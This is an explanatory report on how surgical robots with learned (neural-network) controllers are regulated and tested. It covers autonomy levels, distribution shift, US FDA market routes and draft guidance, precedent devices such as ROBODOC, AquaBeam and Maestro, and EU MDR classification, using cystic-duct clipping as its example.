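# Regulation and Safety Evidence for Surgical Robots with Learned Control, from Phantom Tests to First Use in Patients

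## What a surgical robot with learned control is, and who regulates it

A surgical robot holds surgical instruments and moves them with software-controlled motors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first one, a camera holder named AESOP, in 1993 (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci system dominates the field, reported more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*.

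In nearly all of those operations, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional camera image and steers the instruments by hand, while the patient lies under a cart with three or four mechanical arms. FDA's page for patients and doctors, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, describes the device as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. That description is becoming less accurate, because some robots now carry out parts of a procedure themselves. In a few of them, engineers trained the software that controls the motion or the camera view on data instead of writing rules for it. To bring such a device to patients, a manufacturer has to show regulators that it is safe enough, with evidence that begins in simulation and ends in the operating room.

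### One task under three kinds of control

A short step in gallbladder removal shows the difference. The cystic duct, a tube a few millimetres wide, connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Before cutting it, the surgeon closes it with small clips, usually two on the side that stays in the body and one on the side that comes out. A clip on the wrong tube, especially the main bile duct, can cause lasting harm.

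With a surgeon-operated robot, the surgeon finds the duct on the screen, steers the clip applier to it and squeezes the hand control to close the clip. The software scales down the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremor, but the surgeon alone decides where and when to place the clip.

With a robot that executes a surgeon's plan, the surgeon would mark the clip sites on the image and start the sequence. The arm would then move to each mark and close a clip, following a path that hand-written code computes from the coordinates. Robots of this kind have treated patients for years, mostly where the target stays still. The August 2026 review *Surgery 4.0* describes machines that mill bone for a joint implant once the surgeon has approved the plan, and lasers that reshape the cornea once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. A duct is a harder target because it slides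 and stretches when an instrument touches it.

A robot with a learned controller would use each camera image to produce the next small movement, many times a second, until the clip closed. No engineer would have written down what a cystic duct looks like or how to approach one. Training would have encoded this in the numerical parameters of a neural network. The controller's main attraction is that it could follow a duct that moved, but nobody can tell from the code what it will do with a duct that looks unusual.

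*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, a 2021 review by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, distinguishes "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. Automatic behaviour is predictable and tolerates only small variations in conditions. An autonomous system copes with large variations by replanning its task, using explicit knowledge such as logical rules. The bone mill is automatic. The learned controller does not fit either category well, because it may adapt to large changes without containing a plan that an engineer could inspect.

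### How a controller learns, and what can go wrong

A learned controller, then, is software that turns sensor data into robot motion and whose behaviour comes from training on demonstrations, simulation or trial and error. Researchers call it a policy. One common training method is behaviour cloning, which the 2023 review *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions* defines as learning a policy by imitating an expert's labelled examples. For the duct, each example would pair a camera image oᵢ with the movement aᵢ that a surgeon made at that instant. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π to make the total error

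Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

as small as possible, so that the policy's movements come close to the surgeon's. The other main method, reinforcement learning, replaces the recorded surgeon with a score: the controller tries movements, usually in simulation, and training favours those that earn more.

A controller with a low error on recorded images may still place a clip badly. The formula measures error one movement at a time, on images produced by the surgeon's movements. When the controller drives, a small error shifts the instrument, so the next image differs slightly from any in the recordings, and the next movement may be worse. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Distribution shift can also have causes other than the controller's errors, such as a different brand of camera, a duct thickened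 by inflammation, or blood across the lens. The January 2024 review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* lists trouble with situations absent from training among the main limitations of autonomous surgical robots. The controller will usually still output a movement in such situations, and the movement itself does not show that the image was unfamiliar.

Regulators care a great deal about whether the parameters θ can change after release. In a frozen model they stay fixed until the manufacturer issues an update, so the software in the operating room is the software that was tested. Distribution shift can still degrade its performance, because hospitals and patients change. An adaptive model keeps changing in use, or the manufacturer retrains it on data from use, so test results from before release may describe a version that is no longer running. In a 2025 white paper, the surgeons' society SAGES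 pointed out that the present device classes date from an era of fixed functions and fit AI systems poorly.

Developers test a learned controller in a series of settings, each closer to a patient than the last:

- Simulation, in which both the robot and the anatomy are software. Thousands of attempts cost little, but the tissue behaves only as well as its model.
- A phantom, which is an artificial model of anatomy made of silicone, gel or printed plastic. The arm, camera and clips are real.
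- Ex vivo tissue, meaning tissue removed from the body, for instance a pig's gallbladder and liver from a slaughterhouse. It tears and stretches like tissue, without blood flow or breathing.
- A live animal (in vivo, in a living body), in which the target moves with each breath and vessels bleed.
- A patient, with human anatomy and usually with the disease that made the operation necessary.

Each step from phantom to animal to patient is a distribution shift. A controller that clips a clean silicone duct every time may fail on a wet one, and success in a healthy young pig does not show that it will work on a scarred human gallbladder.

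### Levels of autonomy

Regulators and surgeons also need a way to describe how much of the work a robot does. Most of the literature uses a six-level scale from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial in *Science Robotics* that adapted the idea of levels from self-driving cars. The table applies each level to the duct and gives the number of robots that Lee and colleagues later placed at that level.

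| Level | Division of work | Clipping the duct at this level | Robots in the review by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | The surgeon steers the applier and closes each clip | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control and the robot gives some guidance | The surgeon steers, and the arm resists if the tip nears the main bile duct | 42 (86%) |
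| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The surgeon marks the sites and the robot places the clips | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | The robot proposes clip sites, the surgeon approves them, and the robot proceeds | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot identifies the duct and decides where and when to clip it | 0 |
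| 5, full autonomy | No human needed | The robot performs the whole operation alone | 0 |

Authors assign autonomy levels inconsistently. Yang and colleagues put surgeon-steered robots with motion scaling at Level 0, and Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci at the same level. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for equipment without a robot, so many of their 42 Level 1 robots would be Level 0 on the 2017 scale. They put bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 4. A claim that a robot has "reached Level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

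The levels also leave out how the software acquired its behaviour, which matters most for a learned controller. A Level 1 robot can contain a neural network, even though a Level 3 robot can run entirely on hand-written code. The levels don't measure risk either. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure, and a Level 2 robot working next to the main bile duct could do far more damage than a Level 3 robot transplanting hair.

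### What the FDA has authorised

To survey marketed robots, Lee and colleagues downloaded every FDA record of a 510(k) clearance (for devices equivalent to one already on the market) or De Novo classification (for new types of moderate-risk device) decided from January 2015 onward. They added records from the agency's device identifier register and repeated the search in December 2023. They screened 37,981 records, reviewed 6,445 documents in full and grouped the relevant ones into 49 distinct robots, merging older generations with their successors. They left out radiotherapy and focused-ultrasound robots, which need no incision. One researcher screened the records by hand, relying on FDA summaries and manufacturers' websites, so borderline ratings are best read as one person's informed judgement.

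Of the 49 robots, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three Level 3 robots. One of those three mills bone for hip and knee implants, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. The January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 6% figure for Level 3 but gives suturing and tissue manipulation as examples, although none of the three robots does either.

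By the end of 2023, FDA documents recorded machine learning in only two of the 49 robots, Asensus Surgical's Senhance and Brainlab's Cirq. It helped with automated camera control, digital measurement and registration, the step that aligns a scan with the patient on the table. Three more manufacturers advertised machine learning on their websites, but their FDA summaries did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not try to resolve this discrepancy. None of the robots with Level 3 autonomy had machine learning in its FDA documents.

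Later authorisations follow this pattern. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a presentation by a deputy office director at the FDA, gives two recent examples. One is Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose learned software moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in view. The other, from Covidien, only marks on the screen where an instrument left the picture. Neither touches tissue autonomously. The professional society RAPS, reporting on an FDA workshop in December 2026 in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, puts the number of robotic systems with marketing authorisation at more than 50. The difference between that total and Lee and colleagues' 49 is not the number of new robots, because their count covers a limited period and merges product generations.

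Learned functions on the market in late 2026 do narrow jobs, and whole procedures under learned control have been shown only on removed tissue and in animals. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. The bone mills and eye lasers are not exceptions, since they execute a plan that a surgeon has approved. News coverage can also make surgeon-operated robots seem autonomous. When humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026, surgeons operated them throughout (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*).

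### Who decides

In the United States, the FDA grants the investigational device exemption (IDE), which permits a study of an unauthorised device in people, and later decides whether the company may sell the device. Much depends on the intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, who will use it and on whom. The agency regulates devices but generally not the practice of medicine. Yang and colleagues expected robots to make this division harder to maintain, because a robot at Level 5 autonomy, and possibly at Level 4, would itself be practising medicine. They suggested that the FDA might certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

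The FDA has not yet written rules for that situation. In September 2026 it published a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots, which covers topics from control delay and instrument motion to clinical data and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026). Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) reports that the draft excludes autonomous robots and those steered from outside the operating room, though the agency notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. On 2 and 3 December, the FDA held a workshop on those two groups, which its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes as a way to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients. The same page includes a notice that federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in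 place of "artificial intelligence".

The European Union divides the regulation of medical devices among several bodies instead of giving it to a single agency like the FDA. A notified body is a private organisation, such as TÜV SÜD in Germany, that an EU state has designated to assess medical devices. It examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical file, including the clinical evidence, and if satisfied it issues the certificate that allows the manufacturer to apply the CE mark and sell across the Union. It does not authorise the first study in people. For a new kind of robot, the certificate normally comes after that study, which supplies part of the evidence in the file.

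In each EU state, a national regulator called the competent authority decides whether a clinical investigation may go ahead. In France this is the medicines and devices agency, ANSM. The authority reviews the investigation plan and the evidence that the device is ready for it. A study in several countries involves the authority of each. The authority also oversees devices already on sale and can restrict or withdraw one that proves dangerous, even if it is certified.

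An ethics committee independent of the manufacturer reviews the study to protect its participants. Its members ask whether the expected benefit justifies the risk, whether the consent form tells patients plainly that software will control some of the movements, and what happens to a patient who is injured. In the EU, a study cannot begin in a country if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for that whole country. In the US, the equivalent is an institutional review board, and a study of a device that poses a significant risk needs approval from both the board and the FDA.

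## Choosing a route to market in the United States

Before a company can sell a surgical robot in the United States, it has to work out which kind of application the FDA will accept. The type of application largely determines how much clinical evidence the company needs and how long it will wait. The robot from the previous section that clips the cystic duct by itself is a useful example because no existing route fits it well.

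### Writing the intended use

The company starts by stating the robot's intended use. It could describe a device that holds and moves a clip applier under the surgeon's continuous control, as existing robots do, or one that locates the cystic duct and places clips on it, a task surgeons have always done themselves. The company cannot claim only the first use and then sell software that does the second, because the FDA also infers intended use from advertising and from the design of the device.

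The company also writes the indications for use, which name the patients and procedures. It can sell more robots with broad indications, but each addition can start a dispute about evidence. In December 2025, the FDA cleared Intuitive's da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, an operation that removes breast tissue and keeps the skin and nipple. In February 2026, petitioners asked the agency to rescind that clearance or remove mastectomy from it (Northeastern University School of Law, 2026). They call the use unproven and also want the FDA to restore two safety warnings about robotic mastectomy, from 2019 and 2021, that it removed in 2024.

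FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* argues against demanding long-term cancer outcomes, because manufacturers offer a better surgical tool and do not claim to treat cancer. This argument is reasonable when the surgeon makes every cut, but it weakens as software takes over the cutting, because the patient's outcome then depends partly on the software's decisions.

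### Finding the device class

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as simple hand-held instruments, need only general controls, which include registration and the reporting of injuries. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular animal test. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA).

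The FDA stated in a 2015 workshop notice, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, that surgeon-controlled robots are in Class II. A typical recent entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) is a set of da Vinci instruments with force feedback, listed under the regulation for endoscopes and their accessories. Intuitive submitted the instruments on 12 December 2025, and the FDA cleared them 89 days later.

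US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but Agler, the FDA deputy office director, pointed out in August 2026 that the exemption does not cover software that processes medical images. A program that only advised the surgeon, for example by outlining the cystic duct on the screen, would therefore still be a device.

### Looking for a predicate

To stay in Class II by the ordinary route, the company needs a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market to which it can claim "substantial equivalence". The law sets two conditions:

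1. The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If they differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective.

If the company names the da Vinci as its predicate, it is doubtful that the two devices have the same intended use, because the da Vinci does not decide where a clip goes. The technology also differs in ways that raise new questions. For the da Vinci, reviewers ask whether the instrument tip follows the surgeon's hand accurately and promptly. For the learned controller, they would have to ask whether it recognises a duct thickened by inflammation, whether it stops when it cannot find one, and whether the surgeon can notice a mistake in time. Tests on the da Vinci cannot provide a benchmark for these questions,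 because the surgeon using it identifies the duct and decides when to stop.

Agler warned manufacturers that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so that "what was a Class II device may require PMA". The FDA does not accept a split predicate, in which a company takes the intended use from one device, such as the da Vinci, and the autonomy from another, such as a bone-milling robot. A single predicate has to support both the intended use and the autonomy.

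The FDA has cleared robots with some autonomy by the equivalence route, including one that moves the surgeon's camera by itself and another that mills bone. It has not published a threshold of autonomy beyond which a robot no longer qualifies for that route. Surgeons and regulators were still discussing the matter in July 2026, when the Society for Robotic Surgery's meeting agenda, *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026), included the question "When does automation change the regulatory question rather than simply add features?"

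### Choosing between the routes

A new type of device without a predicate falls into Class III automatically, whatever its risk. The company can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to classify it as Class I or II instead. If the agency agrees, it writes a new regulation with special controls for that type of device.

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show | FDA's review goal |
|---|---|---|---|
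| 510(k) | A predicate exists | Substantial equivalence, with clinical data only if laboratory and animal tests leave questions open | 90 days |
| De Novo | No predicate, low to moderate risk | That general and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 150 days |
| PMA | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for this device, normally from a clinical trial, plus a manufacturing inspection | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |
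| Humanitarian device exemption | A condition affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the US | That the probable benefit outweighs the risk | 75 days |

The FDA stops its review clock while it waits for a company's answers, so the calendar time is longer, and preparing the evidence usually takes much longer than the review. By law, a De Novo request costs 30% of the PMA fee and a 510(k) costs 4.5%. In fiscal 2026, the fees were about $579,000 for a PMA, $174,000 for a De Novo request and $26,000 for a 510(k). The humanitarian exemption would not help the clip-placing robot, because surgeons remove gallbladders from hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

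That leaves De Novo or PMA. The company could argue for De Novo on the grounds that the surgeon watches throughout and can remove a misplaced clip before anyone cuts the duct. Reviewers might answer that a clip on the main bile duct can injure it before it is removed, and that a surgeon who trusts the robot may cut anyway. If special controls cannot reduce that risk to a moderate level, the device stays in Class III and needs a PMA.

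A De Novo device becomes a predicate for later 510(k)s, so competitors benefit from the first company's work. A PMA covers only the product it approves, and a later change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement. RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes* (2026) reports proposals that may change the De Novo process under the next agreement on industry user fees.

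### The risks the FDA expects a company to address

In the same presentation, Agler listed six risks that autonomy may introduce. The right-hand column applies each one to the clip-placing robot.

| Risk in Agler's presentation | What it could mean at the cystic duct |
|---|---|
| The machine acts on an error before the user can interrupt | The clip closes on the wrong tube before the surgeon reacts |
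| Patient harm | A torn vessel bleeds, or bile leaks into the abdomen |
| Users reject the automation | The surgeon takes over every time, and the benefit disappears |
| Failure to adapt | The duct is unusually short or buried in scar tissue |
| Automation bias, or deferring to a system that is wrong | The surgeon doubts the target but assumes the software knows better |
| Loss of situational awareness | After many uneventful cases, the surgeon watches less closely and takes over too late |

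Only some of these problems are faults in the controller. Automation bias and loss of awareness come from how the supervising surgeon interacts with the software. They may get worse as the controller improves, because a surgeon who rarely sees a failure has less reason to expect one.

Agler's possible mitigations are human factors testing (watching representative users work with the device), benchtop performance tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. These are all tests, which can measure a hazard without reducing it. If surgeons in a human factors study approve clips on the wrong tube, the company still has to change the design, perhaps by making the robot pause before the clip closes, and then test again. The list also does not match each test to a risk, so the company has to do that itself and defend its choices. For example,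 bench measurements of accuracy would give the FDA no evidence about automation bias.

Agler also listed the expected benefits, including more consistent performance, less fatigue for the surgeon and access to procedures where specialists are scarce. These benefits matter to the choice of route because the FDA weighs benefits against risks in De Novo and PMA reviews. A company that can show only that its robot is as good as a surgeon will find it harder to justify a new hazard.

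### Asking the FDA early

A company should get the FDA's feedback on these choices through a pre-submission, in which it describes the device, proposes a route and a set of tests, and asks reviewers specific questions. According to Agler, the agency sends written feedback within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that is sooner, and the meeting typically takes place 70 to 75 days after the request. A company that wants only written answers also gets them within 70 days.

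The company developing the clip-placing robot could ask whether the FDA sees a new intended use, which special controls might support a De Novo request, and whether reviewers would accept a trial that compares the robot with surgeons. These questions would be more useful than "Is our testing adequate?" The FDA's answers are not binding, but they are the best available guide to a route that nobody has taken. A company can also ask the agency to decide whether a planned study poses a significant risk and therefore needs an investigational device exemption. The decision takes 90 days.

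The FDA also runs a Breakthrough Devices Program, which gives companies more frequent contact with reviewers and prioritises their submissions, but does not lower the standard for authorisation.

### The September 2026 draft guidance

The FDA published draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026, more than ten years after it held a workshop on them in 2015. In a discussion paper from that year, published by FDAnews (2015), its staff wrote that "fully autonomous robotic surgical technology may be developed". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the robot guidance as under construction. Medmarc, which insures device makers, says the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre.

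The draft recommends laboratory and clinical testing to support a premarket submission. According to Kelly, its topics include system stability and latency (the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument), motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. The draft describes these robots as teleoperated, software-controlled systems.

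The draft's scope matters most to a company with a learned controller. The draft excludes autonomous robots, though the FDA says parts of it may be relevant to them. According to Medmarc, it covers robots under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner and excludes robotic catheters.

A surgeon who watches the robot place clips, ready to stop it, is providing "supervision" in the ordinary sense. But the robot is also autonomous under the definition Agler used a month earlier, which covers devices that perform tasks or make decisions with "limited or no human intervention". A company in this position should ask in its pre-submission which reading applies, because it cannot safely assume that the draft's tests are sufficient or that the FDA will ignore them.

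Much of the draft would carry over in any case, since sterilisation and cybersecurity do not depend on whether a surgeon or a learned controller steers. Latency would need a different definition, because a learned controller does not follow a surgeon's hand. The relevant delays become the time from camera image to movement and the time from the surgeon's stop command to a halt. Surgeons would have to learn when to intervene as well as how to steer. The draft's list of topics has no obvious place for the central question about a learned controller, which is how it behaves on anatomy unlike that in its training data.

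Other FDA documents address part of that gap. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering marketing submissions and management over the product's life. It also has guidance on devices with physiologic closed-loop control, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, as some ventilators do. Agler named both as possibly applicable to autonomous devices. A learned surgical robot has something in common with the devices each one covers, but a ventilator usually responds to a few measured numbers, while the clip-placing robot has to interpret an image of moving tissue.

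The robot guidance may change before it takes effect. The FDA has made finalising it, together with the AI guidance, a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In a letter of 23 November 2026, the trade association AdvaMed urged the agency to make the document more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. Other commenters asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and for answers on animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

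### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA took up the excluded robots at its December 2026 workshop. According to Medmarc, the questions for discussion covered terminology, the most important technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and what future policy should take into account, including for devices still in development. Terminology matters because, until "autonomous" has an agreed boundary, a company cannot tell from the text whether the draft guidance covers its robot.

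Workshop participants heard that "developments in multiple fields" have accelerated the autonomous capabilities of robots, according to RAPS. Public money is part of the reason. In August 2026 the health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots that treat strokes through the blood vessels, and for surgical microrobots. The developers of these robots will need a route to market, and for now they can work from the general rules and the questions raised at the workshop.

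### Three precedents

The FDA has already authorised robots that cut or move by themselves, which gives a company something firmer than draft documents.

ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip. The surgeon plans the implant's position on a CT scan and fixes the leg in place. The robot then aligns the plan with the bone and cuts along a computed path while the surgeon holds a stop control. A hospital in Sacramento first used it on a patient in 1992, but the FDA cleared it only in 2008, through a 510(k). In 2019 the FDA cleared ROBODOC's successor, TSolution One, for knee replacement, also through a 510(k).

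The clinical evidence was mixed. In a controlled US trial published in 1998, surgeons used ROBODOC for 65 patients and conventional tools for 62. X-rays showed that implants fit better in the ROBODOC group, and three thigh bones fractured during conventional surgery, with none during robotic surgery. But hip scores did not differ between the groups, and the robotic operations took longer and caused more blood loss. The later knee study followed 115 patients and had no randomised comparison group.

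A German study, published in 2003 in the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, was more troubling. Surgeons had to abandon the robot in 13 of 74 operations. They completed the milling with it in the other 61 patients, 11 of whom (18%) later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of 80 (4%) after conventional surgery, even though the robot had placed the implants more accurately. When surgeons reoperated on the worst cases, they found a torn tendon at the side of the hip in every one.

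ROBODOC therefore shows that a robot can cut tissue on its own and still reach the market through a 510(k), but it offers little help with a learned controller. Bone is rigid and ROBODOC's path is set before cutting starts, so an engineer can compare the finished cavity with the plan. A learned controller working on a moving duct produces its path during the procedure, so a bench test has no plan to compare it with. The German results also show that measuring precision at the target is not enough, because a robot can reach the target precisely and still harm the patient on the way.

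AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate with a high-speed jet of salt water. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot moves the jet within that boundary. The FDA granted AquaBeam's De Novo request in December 2017.

The main evidence came from WATER, a randomised trial at 17 centres. In the trial, 116 men had treatment with AquaBeam and 65 had the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes tissue with a heated wire loop. After six months, symptom scores on a 35-point scale had improved by 16.9 points with AquaBeam and 15.1 with the standard operation, enough to show that AquaBeam was not inferior. After three months, 26% of the AquaBeam group and 42% of the comparison group had had a complication as the trial defined it, including lasting sexual or urinary problems.

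The FDA's special controls for waterjet systems that remove prostate tissue are the closest model for a soft-tissue robot. They require clinical data on symptoms and all adverse events, animal tests showing that the jet spares neighbouring tissue, measurements of targeting accuracy, and training in how to override or stop the cutting. In 2024 the FDA cleared HYDROS, the successor to AquaBeam. Its AI software proposes the boundary of the tissue to be removed, and the surgeon accepts or adjusts it before cutting begins.

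A learned controller that cuts would lose that checkpoint, because it would make new choices while cutting. Trial size is also a problem. If a serious error never occurs among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 2.6% for the 116 men in the AquaBeam group. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 0.3% of gallbladder removals, so a company would need about 1,000 patients without such an injury to show that its robot is no worse. WATER was large enough to compare symptoms, but a trial of that size could not rule out a higher rate of bile duct injury, the most important risk at the cystic duct.

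Moon Surgical's Maestro has arms that hold the camera and instruments while the surgeon stands at the operating table. The FDA first cleared it in 2022. A later 510(k), K242323, added the learned software mentioned in the previous section, which keeps a chosen instrument in view. Agler gives no clinical results for it. Moon Surgical has since obtained authorisation for a plan of future software changes.

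Maestro's clearance shows that a learned controller can move a robot during surgery and stay within the equivalence route. A camera-tracking error usually shows at once as a badly framed picture, so the surgeon can stop working and move the camera, but an error with a blade may do damage before the surgeon sees it. The clearance therefore leaves open how a company should show that a controller recognises unfamiliar anatomy, and how quickly a surgeon can interrupt it when it touches tissue.

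No authorised robot cuts tissue under learned control. ROBODOC and AquaBeam cut tissue under hand-written control, and Maestro has learned control but does not use it on tissue. A company could cite all three in a pre-submission to justify particular test methods, but it could not combine them into a single predicate.

### Would the robot be practising medicine?

Another objection is that the FDA may be the wrong body to judge a highly autonomous robot. Yang and colleagues argue that such a robot would be practising medicine, and the argument has some force. US states license doctors to decide where to cut and when to stop, and federal law forbids the FDA to interfere with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. On this view, the FDA would be doing a medical board's work if it approved a robot's surgical judgement.

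The reply is that the legal definition of a device covers machines intended to treat disease or to affect the structure or function of the body, however many decisions they make. The protection for medical practice belongs to health care practitioners, and a robot is not one. The FDA also already regulates machines that choose treatment without a doctor present. Agler lists insulin pumps that adjust their own dose, implanted heart devices that correct abnormal rhythms, and surgical robots with autonomous features as examples of autonomous devices.

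The reply seems right about jurisdiction, but it doesn't settle what happens after authorisation, because surgeons may lawfully use a device outside its indications. A surgeon steering a robot by hand can apply their own skill to a new use, whereas a learned controller is limited by its training. If the company tested the controller on patients without acute inflammation and a surgeon starts it on a badly inflamed gallbladder, the law treats the choice as medical judgement, even though nobody has tested the software under that distribution shift.

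The FDA can partly address this by requiring a warning when it clears a 510(k) device and expects a harmful use outside the label. Its list of guidance planned for fiscal 2026 included one on such limitations. A company can go further and program the robot not to start when the camera shows conditions outside its tested range, though that works only if the software can recognise them.

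## Classification and certification in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, or MDR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017), has 22 rules that put every device in Class I, IIa, IIb or III according to its intended use (the EU term is "intended purpose"). The manufacturer does not have to find a predicate. It applies the rules, as the European Commission's *Medical device classification* explains, and the notified body checks the result. If the two disagree, the competent authority of the manufacturer's home state decides.

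The class determines how closely the notified body examines the device and whether the company must run a clinical investigation. Four rules matter for the robot that clips the cystic duct, and they lead to different classes. When several rules apply, the highest class prevails, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which the national authorities sit (MDCG, 2021).

### Classifying the clip-placing robot

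| Rule | Devices it covers | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Surgically invasive devices in use for less than an hour | IIa |
| 9 | Powered devices that treat the patient by administering or exchanging energy | IIa, or IIb if the energy is potentially hazardous |
| 11 | Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIb or III, if the rule applies |
| 22 | Powered treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines treatment | III, if the rule applies |

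Rule 6, which causes little argument, puts an ordinary hand-held clip applier in Class I as a reusable surgical instrument. The Class I exception for reusable instruments does not cover those connected to a powered device, so the robot's applier is in Class IIa. Devices made for direct contact with the heart, the brain or certain large vessels are in Class III. The MDR's list of vessels includes the arteries of the brain, so the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding would be in Class III whatever software they ran. The list also includes the aorta, but not the small artery that supplies the gallbladder. The clips are a separate product and fall under Rule 8 because they stay in the body. That rule puts metal clips in Class IIb and clips that the body absorbs in Class III.

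Under Rule 9, the company could argue that the robot administers no energy because its motors only position an instrument and the clip provides the treatment. The notified body could answer that the jaws press on tissue with motor force, much as a powered drill does. Classification also depends on where the energy is applied, and the main bile duct is very close. This points to Class IIb. If the robot also sealed vessels with electric current, the company could no longer argue that it administers no energy.

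Whether Rule 11 applies depends on what the software produces. Software that drives a device takes that device's class, and this includes a controller that only outputs movements. If the same software also outlines the duct on the screen for the surgeon to approve, it supplies information for a treatment decision, so Rule 11 applies. The class then depends on the harm a wrong decision may cause. It is IIb for a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and III for death or irreversible deterioration. A clip on the main bile duct often leads to another operation and can cause permanent liver damage, so the class depends on whether one judges by the usual harm or the worst. Rule 11 therefore covers the safer design, which waits for the surgeon's approval, but might not cover a controller with no display.

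Rule 22 is the hardest to apply. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators, which read the heart's rhythm and determine whether a shock is needed. BSI, a notified body, notes in its chart of the rules that Class III applies only to devices that "significantly determine the patient management".

The rule arguably applies because a learned controller runs in a closed loop. Each camera image leads to a movement that changes the next image, and the software's recognition of the duct determines where the clip goes. One could object that recognising anatomy is not diagnosis, since the surgeon has already diagnosed the gallstones and decided to operate. If any sensor in a feedback loop counted as diagnostic, the rule would also cover every motorised instrument that measures its own position. This objection is weaker if the company adds a check that stops the robot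 from starting on an inflamed gallbladder, because software that detects inflammation and changes the treatment in response is hard to distinguish from a diagnostic function.

Class IIb is defensible for a version in which the surgeon approves each clip site. Class III fits better for a version that finds the duct and closes the clip on its own, because the software then makes the decision that most affects the patient. A company that is unsure should plan for Class III. If it plans for IIb and the authority disagrees, it may lack the clinical investigation that Class III normally requires.

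### What the notified body examines

The notified body reviews the full technical documentation of each Class III device. For most Class IIb devices, it reviews at least one representative device from each group of similar products. A start-up with a single Class IIb robot gains little from this sampling, because the notified body will review that robot.

The technical documentation describes the device's design, manufacturing process, risk analysis and tests, and shows how the device meets each of the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. For software, these include repeatable and reliable performance, and development according to the state of the art. The requirements do not mention training data. A reviewer can still ask which hospitals the gallbladder recordings came from, because this information is needed to judge reliability, but the MDR sets no criteria for judging the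 answer.

Auditors also visit the company to examine its quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, build and monitor its products. For a learned controller, they would want to see who labels the recordings, how the company tracks which data produced which parameters, and who can approve a release. After certification, the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

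The clinical evaluation is the company's assessment of all the clinical data on the device, from its own studies and from the literature. The notified body, which needs people with clinical expertise for this work, writes its own report on the evaluation. It can refuse a certificate or issue one with conditions, such as limiting the robot to patients without acute inflammation or requiring a further study after launch. A certificate lasts at most five years.

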